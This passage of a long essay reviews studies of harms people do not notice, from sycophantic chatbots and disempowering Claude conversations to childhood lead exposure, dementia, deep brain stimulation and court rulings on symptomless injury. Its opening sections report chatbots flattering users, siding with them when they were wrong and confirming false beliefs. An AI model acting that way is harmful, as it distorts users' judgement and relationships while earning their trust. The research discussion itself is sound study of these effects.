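Chatbots can also influence people by flattering them or affirming their views too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 leading AI models with human advisers. The models affirmed what users had done 49 per cent more often than the advisers did. When given posts from an online forum whose members had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

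The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Some talked to a sycophantic chatbot and others to one that disapproved of what they had done. The sycophantic chatbot left people about 25 per cent more convinced they had been in the right, and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

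Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the chatbots had only repeated the participants' own views. This may make the influence harder to notice. A friend's flattery is easier to discount because we know that friends take our side. In one experiment, people who thought their adviser was more objective were also more affected by its approval.

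Telling people that they were dealing with a machine did not protect them from its influence, just as the warnings about autocomplete had not. Cheng and colleagues gave participants identical replies and said that some came from a person and some from an AI system. People trusted the replies less if they thought an AI had written them, but the replies influenced them just as much.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison. They had tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as approval. The difference between the groups may therefore be partly due to disapproval making people doubt themselves. The results show that the two chatbots left people with different opinions of their own conduct, but not how much either group's opinions had changed.

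### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were working at Anthropic, so the study had access to data that outsiders rarely see, but the company was also studying its own product. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the classifications were within one severity level of a human's.

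Sharma and colleagues define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Because a transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning that something in the conversation could lead to it. They counted disempowerment as *actualised* when the conversation contained signs that it had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written for her.

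| Type of distortion | What creates the potential | Severe potential | Actualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant could lead the user to believe something false, for example by confirming a delusion | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user leaves moral judgements to the assistant | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Action | The user leaves decisions or actions that involve her values to the assistant | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

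These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality. The risk also varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three types, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential positively more often than usual. One explanation is that people like being agreed with and don't see the risk. Another, which the study also allows for, is that many wanted to hand over a decision and were content with the result.

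Ratings are more informative about whether people notice a change when the user's beliefs or actions had actually changed. Conversations in which a user had adopted a false belief still got better ratings than average, and most of these users went on believing it. Ratings were much worse when a user had acted against their own values. Some users had sent a romantic partner or relative a message the assistant had drafted, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

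People may notice distorted actions more readily than distorted beliefs, because a message can provoke an angry reply within minutes, whereas a false belief can go unchallenged for years. But the study's method exaggerates this difference. The researchers used regret as one of the main signs of a distorted action, so they would have missed most users who acted against their values and never regretted it.

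The same problem affects the one empty cell in the table. In the week's sample, Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user had actually adopted a value judgement that was not her own. They say this does not show that there were none. Their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation. A user might realise it the next day and not return to tell the chatbot, or years later, as some people do after losing themselves in a relationship, or never.

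Finding no cases rules out little, as some invented numbers show. The researchers describe 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting value judgements. Suppose that one in ten of these, about 788, left someone with a judgement that was not her own, and that one in a thousand of those people said so before the conversation ended. The chance of finding no cases would then be 45 per cent (0.999⁷⁸⁸). If nobody ever noticed, the researchers would find none, however many people were affected.

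The rated conversations are another reason for caution. Sharma and colleagues report that users rated conversations with actualised distortion of value judgements well below average, so the same classifiers must have flagged some of these conversations in the rated set. People who leave ratings are not typical users, so these cases don't show how common the problem is, but they do suggest that it occurs.

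### Trials that follow people for weeks

Sharma and colleagues could only examine single conversations, so they could not see whether anyone changed over months of use. Some recent trials have followed the same people for several weeks. The most informative, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

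By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. That is a small difference, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. No participant could have noticed it herself, since it appeared only when the researchers compared the groups. Sycophancy had no significant effect on several other outcomes:

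- how much time people spent with others
- how well they felt that other people understood them
- their intellectual humility, meaning their readiness to accept that they might be wrong
- how favourably they rated themselves compared with the average person.

The trial also had a neutral chatbot, which helps with the question the *Science* experiments left open. People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who used the neutral one. This suggests that some of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the disapproving chatbot, although being certain of a view is not quite the same as thinking one was right in a quarrel.

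*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial that measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. According to the summary of that trial in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants talked to ChatGPT for four weeks and became very slightly less lonely, but also socialised very slightly less. Those who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants decided how long to talk, so loneliness may just as easily have caused the long conversations as resulted from them.

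Trials have also produced conflicting results on whether people grow attached to a chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, participants felt closer to the chatbot, disclosed more to it and thought it more competent with each session, whichever version they used. The study does not claim that the closeness caused the disclosure. In an earlier study by Croes and Antheunis (2021), people had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot over three weeks and became less attracted to it and less willing to confide in it. Better chatbots may explain the difference. If so, results from even five years ago are a poor guide to the effects of current products.

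Three or four weeks is very short compared with the twenty years over which Nora changed. Most of the experiments are much shorter, and measure one attitude after one session. Their results also can't simply be multiplied to estimate change over years. If a biased writing assistant moved someone by half a point every week, she would go from one end of a five-point scale to the other in eight weeks. Presumably the effect levels off, or other people's opinions pull her back, but Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not test repeated use.

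Findings about opinions also may not apply to character. A person can change her mind about standardised testing and remain as patient, curious and loyal as before. To find out whether people notice slow changes in character, researchers would have to record what participants value and how they behave, wait several years, and then ask them to recall their first answers before showing them the record. They would also need participants whose lives had given them no obvious reason to expect a change.

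## How can harm be shown when the person reports none?

In the experiments on biased writing assistants, most participants denied that the tool had influenced them, and the researchers could tell otherwise only because they had measured everyone's opinions. But a changed opinion is not yet a harm. To show that someone has suffered a harm they don't report, an investigator has three tasks:

1. Detect the change.
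2. Attribute it to a cause.
3. Judge it to be a harm.

For the factory worker, all three tasks are fairly easy. A hearing test detects the loss, a comparison with similar men in quiet jobs points to the noise as the cause, and hardly anyone thinks it is good to be unable to follow a conversation. Nora's notes show only that she has changed, not why or whether the change was for the worse.

### A loss that no parent could see

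Severe lead poisoning can cause stomach pains, anaemia, brain damage and death, and doctors have recognised it for centuries. Before 1970, they treated a child's exposure as excessive only if her blood contained at least 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre (µg/dL). A child with a third of that amount usually seemed well, so neither she nor her parents had anything to report. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, the first convincing evidence that such low exposures reduced IQ came in 1979.

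*Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) gives the best-known estimate of the effect. It combines seven studies from the United States, Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia, which followed 1,333 children from birth or infancy until they were between 5 and 10. Researchers took blood samples during that time and gave each child an IQ test.

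| Rise in blood lead (µg/dL) | Estimated loss of IQ points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 | 2.4 to 5.3 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.9 | 1.2 to 2.6 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| 2.4 to 30 | 6.9 | 4.2 to 9.4 |

The first few micrograms of lead do the most damage. In the model that fitted the data best, a rise in blood lead from *a* to *b* lowers IQ by about 2.7 × ln(*b*/*a*) points, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling therefore lowers IQ by about 1.9 points, whether from 5 to 10 or from 10 to 20. Lanphear and colleagues found no threshold below which lead was harmless. Their *Erratum* (2019) corrected mistakes in the Boston data, with only a minor effect on the estimates.

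### Why the loss shows only in a group

IQ scores in the seven studies had a standard deviation of 19.2 points, so children differed from one another by much more than lead could explain. Suppose that children with a blood lead level of 10 µg/dL have lost an average of 3.9 points compared with children at 2.4. If scores follow a bell curve, a child picked at random from the first group will score lower than one from the second only about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if lead had no effect.

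With 1,000 children at each level, the individual differences largely cancel out. Chance would typically separate the two averages by about 0.9 points, so a gap of 3.9 would be very hard to dismiss as chance. Holtcamp (2012) points out in *Brain Tax* that researchers often call such effects "clinically insignificant", a label that describes the effect on an individual child and not the burden on a whole population.

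McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated the IQ loss from childhood lead exposure in the United States. They estimated that over 170 million people alive in 2015 had had more than 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood as young children. They sorted the population into seven bands by childhood blood lead, used figures from Lanphear and colleagues to calculate a typical loss for each band, and multiplied it by the number of people in the band. The estimated total was 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970, when leaded petrol use was near its peak, had lost an average of 5.9 points.

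A shift of that size matters most at the extremes. Suppose that without lead, people born in those five years would have had an average score of 100, with a standard deviation of 15, and that lead lowered every score by 5.9 points. The share scoring below 70, the range in which doctors may diagnose an intellectual disability, would rise from 2.3 to 5.4 per cent. In a group of 20.8 million, that is about 650,000 more people.

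Nobody could list those people. To know how much lead lowered one man's score, we would need the score he would have had without it, which can't be measured. The group's average loss doesn't reveal his loss either, because it would be 3.9 points if every child lost 3.9, but also if one child in ten lost 39 and the rest lost nothing. McFarland and colleagues assigned everyone in a band the same loss because they were estimating a total, so their method can't identify who lost more.

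The total, 824,097,690, is also less certain than it looks. Nationally representative blood tests began only in 1976, so McFarland and colleagues predicted earlier levels from the amount of leaded petrol that Americans used each year. The estimate for people born in the late 1960s depends entirely on such predictions.

### Was it the lead?

Children with more lead in their blood may also have poorer parents, worse housing and less help with reading, all of which could lower their IQ scores. Lanphear and colleagues adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight, and how much stimulation the home provided. Before the adjustment, a doubling of blood lead was associated with a fall of about 3.2 IQ points; after it, the fall was 1.9. The adjustment removed about two-fifths of the association, and better measurements of the home might remove more.

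Lanphear and colleagues' 2005 analysis concentrated on the blood lead test taken nearest to the IQ test because it had the strongest association with IQ. Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, suggested that this association might reflect other circumstances that the analysis had not controlled well. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006) replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* that the investigators, who originally included Ernhart, had agreed in advance to use whichever measure was strongest. This answers the suspicion that they picked the measure after seeing the results, but not the worry about confounding. The other three measures of lead in the 2005 analysis are more helpful, because they also showed losses of between 4.4 and 6.2 IQ points across the range of exposure.

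Other scientists were suspicious of small effects in general. Koller, Levy and colleagues (2005), in *Low-Level Lead Exposure and Intellectual Impairment in Children*, cited a warning against attributing IQ differences of 3 to 10 points to environmental exposure, a range that includes the main estimate for lead.

Researchers cannot ethically give lead to randomly chosen children, but they have given it to rodents and monkeys, where parents' education cannot confound the results. Lanphear and colleagues relied on those experiments as well as on human studies. Researchers in Dunedin, New Zealand, followed a group of children born there in 1972 and 1973. Unusually, the children's lead levels at age 11 were unrelated to social class (a correlation of −0.01). McFarland and colleagues report that in this group, too, people with more lead in childhood tended to move slightly down the social scale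 by midlife, and that lost IQ accounted for about 40 per cent of the association. No single study proves that lead lowers IQ, but explaining away all the results would require a different confounder in each kind of study.

### From intelligence to personality

The loss of IQ is easy to recognize as a harm. As McFarland and colleagues point out, IQ predicts education, occupation, health and wealth, which help people with very different ideas of a good life. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists can therefore all count losing it as a likely harm, even though IQ is not the same as well-being and many people with modest scores are happier than many with high ones. The children also gained nothing from the lead in their blood.

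The same researchers have found changes in character. Reuben, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Childhood Lead Exposure With Adult Personality Traits and Lifelong Mental Health*, followed 579 of the Dunedin children to the age of 38. The researchers sent a personality questionnaire to people whom the participants, as adults, had named as knowing them well. These people rated participants with more lead exposure in childhood as slightly more neurotic, less agreeable and less conscientious. The differences in extraversion and openness to experience were not statistically significant.

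*The impact of childhood lead exposure on adult personality* (Schwaba, Bleidorn and colleagues, 2021) found the same three differences in a sample of over 1.5 million people, measuring exposure by the lead in the air where they grew up. *What Are the Effects of Early-Childhood Exposure to Environmental Lead on Personality?* (Fraas, Lutter and colleagues, 2024) later re-examined whether lead itself was responsible. Duke Today's *20th century lead exposure damaged American mental health* (2024) describes how McFarland's team applied the method it had used for IQ to estimate how many "mental illness points" Americans had gained.

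Researchers can detect and attribute these personality changes in much the same way as changes in IQ, but it is harder to show that they are harmful. Reuben and colleagues call the traits "difficult", citing evidence that poor impulse control, antagonism and negative emotions damage people's love lives, work and health. That is a good reason to call the typical change a harm, but a weaker one for a man who has become less agreeable, has a happy marriage and a good job, and thinks he used to be a pushover.

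### When a relative becomes a stranger

Everyone can take the same IQ test, and a score of 100 means much the same for any two children of the same age, but there is no such scale for how far a person is still herself. The obvious way to judge that is to compare her with what she used to be like, by asking people who knew her then.

In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, most of them spouses of patients with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often makes people dishonest, cold or socially inappropriate. Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement and served as the comparison.

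| Question, with scale | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How deep are the changes? (0 to 100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| How much has the illness impaired daily life? (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The last row shows that the differences did not arise because one disease was more disabling than the others. Strohminger and Nichols then worked out which changes best predicted that a patient would seem like a different person. Changes in moral traits such as honesty, loyalty and compassion were by far the strongest predictor. Other things being equal, one standard deviation more moral change went with 0.73 standard deviations more perceived change of identity. Trouble with language had a small effect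 (a standardised coefficient of 0.15). Memory loss and changes in traits with little moral content, such as curiosity, humour and energy, had no measurable effect.

They suggest that the finding may also apply to psychological change in healthy people. In that case, Nora's old friends in the tenants' group might have found her less changed if she had forgotten every meeting but still cared about the tenants.

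Strohminger and Nichols asked relatives because many people with dementia are unaware of their condition, and because comparing oneself with one's past self requires the memory that the disease damages. In *Caregiver Experience with Frontotemporal Degeneration (FTD)*, Kane, Dodge and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,246 current and former caregivers, and only 36 per cent said the person they cared for was aware or mostly aware of the symptoms.

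Still, the survey measured only how relatives saw the patients. One person supplied all the ratings for each patient, so a wife worn down by years of caring might rate her husband lower on honesty and sameness, and their marriage lower too. The respondents came from online support groups, and a fifth of those who started did not finish. It is also somewhat unclear what they meant, because according to *The moral self and moral duties*, it is hard to separate judgements that someone is the same person from judgements that he is similar to how he was.

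Relationships had deteriorated most where the patient seemed most like a different person. Strohminger and Nichols think the change in perceived identity damaged the relationship. The reverse explanation gave weaker results when they tested it, though a single survey can't settle which came first. Either way, this is good evidence of harm to the wife. It leaves open whether the husband is worse off if he is comfortable and does not miss the man he was, which is the question Nagel asked about the contented adult with an infant's mind.

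### Personality after deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation, a treatment that patients choose, raises the same questions. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, and a small device sends pulses through them. In Parkinson's disease this reduces tremor, stiffness and slowness of movement. Some doctors and relatives have reported that it also changes the patient's personality.

*Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation motor and non-motor outcomes* reports that patients, caregivers and clinicians gave similar ratings before surgery. Afterwards, the patients' ratings of themselves did not change significantly, but their families saw more apathy, less self-restraint and more trouble with planning. The overall score, where higher is worse, was 11.7 from families and 3.7 from patients. The similar ratings before surgery show that families were not simply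 gloomier from the start.

*Becoming more oneself?* describes a similar result from Pham and colleagues, who tested 40 Parkinson's patients before surgery and three months after. Close relatives said the patients had become less inclined to think about consequences before acting, but the patients rated themselves as unchanged. Someone who thinks less about consequences may well also think less about whether he has changed.

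Other findings suggest the opposite. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, 49 patients named the personal characteristics they most feared losing. The patients and their care partners then rated those characteristics over time, and both groups rated them as stronger after stimulation.

These results are compatible. A man may fear losing his sense of humour, get it back when his tremor improves, and also start making rash purchases, something that was not on his list. The samples are small, and the researchers asked about different things at different times. So it is still unclear how often stimulation changes personality, and a family's report of change can't be dismissed just because the average patient in another study did well.

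It is also hard to tell whether deep brain stimulation caused a change, because Parkinson's disease itself affects mood and personality, and other treatments for it can too. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, note the lack of randomised trials, which would show how similar patients fare without the device. Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, included 15 patients with a drug pump and 17 with stimulation, and asked each patient and a relative about changes since the treatment began. Comparing the two groups could help separate the effects of the electrodes from those of the disease, but patients were not randomly assigned to the treatments, and the answers depend on memory.

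People may also disagree about the baseline. Thomson (2020) interviewed 11 pairs of patients and caregivers before and nine months after surgery. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* reports that changes in this study were most pronounced when they accompanied the progression of the disease, and that stimulation restored some patients to the person they had been before they fell ill. A wife who compares her husband with how he was last year may find him unrecognisable, while a brother who remembers him from twenty years ago may think he is becoming himself again.

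### When the patient's own yardstick changes

Medical researchers often have to rely on what patients say, because only patients can report how much pain they feel or how satisfied they are with life. Researchers usually ask the same questions before and after treatment and subtract one score from the other. This works only if the patient means the same thing by "seven out of ten" both times.

Education researchers noticed in the 1970s that people's standards can change between two tests, and the idea later spread to medicine as *response shift*. It has three forms. In recalibration, the numbers on the scale change meaning, for example when a patient who has since experienced severe pain no longer calls a backache "severe". In reprioritisation, she cares less about physical strength and more about a clear mind. In reconceptualisation, she changes her idea of what makes for a good quality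 of life. *The Role of Response-Shift in Studies Assessing Quality of Life Outcomes* connects response shift with the "disability paradox", the finding that many disabled people report a much better quality of life than others expect.

Researchers use the *then-test* to correct for a change of standards. After treatment, the patient rates her present state and, on the same occasion, rates her earlier state again. They hope she will use her present standards for both.

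An invented patient in *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* shows what can go wrong. Bill visits his doctor six months after a prostate operation and rates his health at 5 out of 10. Looking back, he gives himself 9 for the time before the operation. His file shows that he actually said 3. The two methods give opposite results:

- conventional change: 5 − 3 = 2, so Bill has improved
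- then-test change: 5 − 9 = −4, so Bill has got worse
- difference between his two ratings of the earlier state: 9 − 3 = 6.

If the then-test worked perfectly, the 6 points would measure how far Bill's standards had shifted. Bill says he didn't know at the time how bad the symptoms could get, which supports that reading. But when the doctor mentions how anxious Bill had been, Bill admits he had forgotten. So some of the 6 points come from faulty memory, and we can't tell how many from the numbers.

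The then-test depends on people accurately remembering an earlier state, which they often can't do when the change was slow. The title of another study, *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, sums up the objection. Some statistical methods don't rely on hindsight. In one reviewed in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, researchers measure patients at least three times and look for people whose ratings drift away from what a model predicts. The drift may have other causes, though, and according to *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, researchers can't take any method's results at face value until they have dealt with the alternative explanations.

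Even if someone like Nora remembered her old life perfectly, the then-test would have her judge both that life and her new one by the standards she holds at fifty, which assumes that her later values are the ones that count. Also, not every response shift is an error that needs correcting. A woman who learns to live with a wheelchair may rate her life at 8 because it has become good again, and subtracting her "shift" would remove a real recovery from the results.

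### How far to trust relatives

The patient's condition does not impair a relative's memory, and a spouse sees behaviour that a doctor never will. But relatives also have something at stake. In the survey by Kane and colleagues, caregivers most often gave more than 80 hours of care a week. Anyone doing that has reasons to notice trouble that have little to do with how the patient's own life is going. Conversely, a husband who dreads putting his wife in a home may play down her symptoms.

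Suppose a man with Parkinson's has let his wife make the decisions for ten years. After surgery he has more energy and starts to argue with her. She says he has lost his self-restraint, and he says he has recovered. They may agree about what happened in every incident and still disagree about whether the change is for the worse.

Relatives change as well, and researchers have looked for response shift in patients' partners, as in *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer and their partners*. A wife who has slowly got used to her husband's silence may honestly report that he is much as he always was. If a couple withdraw from their friends together over fifteen years, each will confirm the other's account, and neither will be a good witness to the change. A sister who visits once every two years might be a better witness than either of them.

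It also matters whether the witness knows about the suspected cause. The families of surgical patients know the date of the operation and may look for its effects. The people who rated the Dunedin participants in adulthood probably did not know how much lead had been in their friends' blood at age 11, so their expectations are unlikely to have produced the result. But the participants chose their own raters, and a participant who had fallen out with everyone they knew at twenty would not have nominated any of those people.

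Investigators can reduce these problems by getting ratings before the change, asking more than one person, and asking about specific conduct, such as how often the person loses his temper, instead of whether he is "still himself". These precautions make relatives much better at detecting change, but a wife who detects a change in her husband still doesn't have the authority to decide whether he is better off.

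### People who have recovered or left

People who have recovered from depression or addiction, or left a controlling religious group, often say they did not see what it was doing to them until it was over. They have experienced life both during and after it, and they can describe how the change happened, which a blood test cannot show.

People who regret something are more likely to leave it, so the accounts of those who left may not represent everyone who took part. Imagine that 1,000 people join a demanding religious community. Ten years later, 200 have left and talk about it freely, and three-quarters of them (150) say that it damaged them. If all 200 are right about themselves and we know nothing about the 800 who stayed, the true share harmed could be anything from 15 per cent (only the 150) to 95 per cent (the 150 and everyone who stayed). Asking those who stayed would not narrow the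 range much, because most people approve of what they have become.

Former members may be wrong about themselves too. Like everyone else, they reconstruct their past views partly from their present ones, and a person who gave up a marriage or a career to leave has a motive to remember the group as worse than it was. Their testimony is therefore better evidence of what kinds of harm exist and how they work than of how common they are.

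Questioning people who left for reasons unrelated to regret would be more informative. If the community's building burned down and everyone had to go, an investigator could interview all 1,000 a few years later. Something similar can happen with lead. Reuben and colleagues report that adults exposed to lead at work have described themselves as angrier, more tired, more tense and more depressed than less exposed colleagues, and that these symptoms seem to improve when the exposure falls. When a factory cleans up its air, the contented workers stop breathing lead along with the unhappy ones, so the people who can compare life before and after are not only those who regretted their situation. An improvement also helps attribute the symptoms to lead, because it suggests that they were not simply part of the workers' characters.

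### A value premise

Careful investigators can often show that a person has changed, and sometimes show why, even if he insists that he is the same as ever. But measurement alone cannot show that the change harmed him. To get from "lead lowered these children's IQ" to "lead harmed them", we have to add the premise that losing mental ability makes a life go worse, other things being equal. This premise is easy to overlook because almost everyone accepts it.

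Showing that a change of character is harmful also requires a premise about which changes are bad, and people disagree about that. Most of us would accept that losing all concern for other people is bad, though a hedonist might say it is bad mainly for those other people. People agree far less about a change like Nora's. Suppose a large randomised trial showed that moving to a quiet suburb makes activists less political by the age of fifty, and that all their friends noticed the change. Nora could accept these findings and still say that the move was the best thing that ever happened to her.

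One way to set a standard for harm is to ask the person in advance, as the researchers did when they had Parkinson's patients name the traits they most feared losing. The standard is then the patient's own, and nobody can adjust it later to suit the results. This works well for a man who lists his sense of humour, loses it and misses it. If he no longer cares about it, his list still records what he lost, but we have to decide whether to use his earlier or his later values to judge whether the loss harmed him.

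## How do courts treat damage that the injured person has not noticed?

A judge has to decide whether a particular person has suffered damage, whether the defendant caused it, and whether the claim was brought in time. To win compensation for negligence in English law, a claimant must show both that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness left the claimant worse off. Cases about slowly developing lung diseases required judges to decide when a patient who feels nothing has become worse off.

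### When the time limit starts

Legislators limit the time for bringing a claim so that defendants do not have to answer for events that nobody can remember properly. This is reasonable for a broken leg, but with a slow disease the time may run out before the patient knows he has it.

Tom Urie, the claimant in the US Supreme Court case *Urie v. Thompson, Trustee* (1949), worked as a fireman on steam locomotives for about thirty years. The locomotives dropped sand, which was 80 to 90 per cent silica, on the rails for grip. Urie said that badly adjusted equipment released too much sand, so dust blew into the cab. In May 1940 he became too ill to work, and doctors diagnosed silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust. He sued on 25 November 1941. He had to sue within three years of the date his "cause of action accrued", meaning the date he first had grounds to sue.

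The railroad's trustee argued that Urie had been breathing the dust since about 1910, must have contracted silicosis long before November 1938, and so had sued too late. The Court also considered the theory that each breath was a separate wrong. Under that theory, Urie could claim only for the dust he inhaled in his last eighteen months at work, about a twentieth of his total exposure.

Justice Wiley Rutledge rejected both ideas. Under the first, Urie would have been at fault for not diagnosing his disease before he had symptoms, at a moment nobody could identify even in retrospect. Under the second, a man who had moved to a dust-free job more than three years before his diagnosis would have received nothing. Rutledge did not think Congress intended such consequences for "blameless ignorance". He adopted a California court's view that this kind of injury is "the product of a period of time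 rather than a point of time", and that the worker counts as injured only when the accumulated effects show themselves. The Court therefore did not have to determine which breath of dust caused the damage.

The steel dressers in *Cartledge v E. Jopling & Sons Ltd* (1963) lost in the House of Lords because the judges dated their injury from much nearer the start of the disease. They worked in Sunderland and had contracted pneumoconiosis, another disease caused by dust. According to Hansard (1963), the record of debates in the British Parliament, ten of them sued in 1956. Their employer replied that the disease had begun before October 1950, outside the six-year limit that then applied.

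The men's lawyers argued that someone who has no symptoms and does not know he is ill has not yet suffered an injury. This argument is close to the experience requirement, and it would have saved the men's claims by making the time limit for suing start later. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected it. Lord Pearce, whom the UK Supreme Court's *Dryden and others v Johnson Matthey plc* (2018) quotes at length, said that whether a bodily change amounts to damage is a question of fact and degree. If a man does not feel the change and may never feel it, the damage is more likely to be trivial. If he would suffer from it during unusual exertion or an illness, it is more likely to be substantial. The steel dressers had scarred lungs, which made them more vulnerable to bronchitis and tuberculosis and shortened their life expectancy. They had suffered damage without knowing it,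 and the time limit had already passed.

Lord Reid called this result unreasonable and unjustifiable in principle, but thought that the Limitation Act 1939 left him no choice. The Act delayed the start of the time limit in cases of fraud or mistake, which implied that it did not do so in others. He pointed out that even a worker who had regular X-rays might lose most or all of his time to sue before doctors could confirm the disease. Lord Evershed worried that factory workers would need constant medical examinations and would have to protect their rights by suing too early.

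Both judges asked Parliament to change the law, and it did so the same year. In the House of Lords debate, Hansard records a speaker presenting the bill as a remedy for *Cartledge*. The Limitation Act 1963 gave some claimants extra time, and Parliament later replaced its complicated scheme with a simpler date-of-knowledge rule. Under the Limitation Act 1980, a person normally has three years to claim for an injury, counted from the date when the cause of action accrued or from the date of knowledge, whichever is later. The date of knowledge is when the claimant first knew, or reasonably should have known:

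- that the injury was significant
- that it was attributable to the act or omission she is complaining about
- who the defendant was.

An injury is significant if the claimant would reasonably have thought it serious enough to justify suing a defendant who admitted liability and could pay. According to a paper published by the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, this definition is broad and "somewhat circular".

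The rule helps people like the factory worker, since noise-induced hearing loss is one of the New Law Journal's examples of damage that happens long before the claimant knows about it. If he had no earlier reason to suspect the noise, his three years start when a hearing test reveals the loss and its likely cause. The rule would help Nora much less, because it protects people who did not know the facts. She knows that she gave up campaigning, and roughly when. If she decided at seventy that this had been a terrible loss, her values would have changed, but she would have known the facts for decades.

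### When a symptomless change counts as damage

*Cartledge* established that damage can be hidden, but not that every hidden change counts as damage. The House of Lords considered the question again in 2007 in *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co Ltd*, a group of cases about pleural plaques, which are patches of fibrous thickening on the membrane around the lungs that show a person has inhaled asbestos. There were ten claimants at the High Court trial, reported as *Grieves v F.T. Everard & Sons* (2005). Their employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos, and some of the men feared they would develop a fatal disease.

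The plaques almost never cause symptoms and do not turn into anything worse. The asbestos fibres can cause fatal disease, but they would pose the same risk without the plaques. The House of Lords decided unanimously that the men had suffered no damage they could sue for. Lord Hoffmann described damage as an abstract concept of being worse off, physically or economically. He said a physical change is not enough, because it may be neutral or even an improvement, as after a successful operation.

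The men also argued that the plaques, the risk of disease and their anxiety amounted to damage when taken together. New Law Journal's *Pleural plaques* (2008) reports that lawyers called this the "aggregation theory", and that the employers replied that nought plus nought plus nought is still nought. The judges agreed. Their reasoning still allows for damage that builds up from tiny amounts, as in silicosis, where each breath can add a little to the same injury. But a plaque, a risk and a worry are different things, and the judges held that none of them was damage in law on its own. One claimant, Mr Grieves, had become clinically depressed after his diagnosis. Psychiatric illness can count as damage, but he lost because his employer could not reasonably have foreseen that a person of ordinary fortitude would react that way.

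A person who learns that he has asbestos in his lungs may understandably think that his employer has harmed him. The New Law Journal expected the judges' decision that plaques are not damage to end claims for them, but in 2009 the Scottish Parliament passed an Act that allowed those claims in Scotland. Legislators can therefore decide that a change counts as damage even after judges have decided otherwise.

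The claimants in *Dryden* had no symptoms either. They worked in Johnson Matthey factories that made catalytic converters, and the company's failure to clean properly had exposed them to platinum salts. Their immune systems produced an antibody to the salts, a condition called sensitisation. A sensitised person who keeps working with platinum salts will probably develop an allergy, with symptoms such as asthma, a runny nose or skin rashes. She will remain well if she avoids the salts, which hardly anyone encounters outside a few specialised workplaces.

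Johnson Matthey used regular skin tests to find sensitised workers and removed them from the affected areas. Of the three men who took their case to the Supreme Court, one moved to a job that he said paid much less, and the other two were dismissed. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal thought the men had lost money but had not suffered an injury, because the antibody did no harm by itself and the men would not become allergic now that they were away from the salts.

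The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lady Black, who wrote the judgment, relied partly on a concession by the company's barrister that sensitivity to sunlight would have been an injury, because the men could not have carried on with ordinary life. He argued that platinum salts were different because people do not encounter them in everyday life. Lady Black replied that everyday life is "infinitely variable", and that for these men it had included working around platinum salts.

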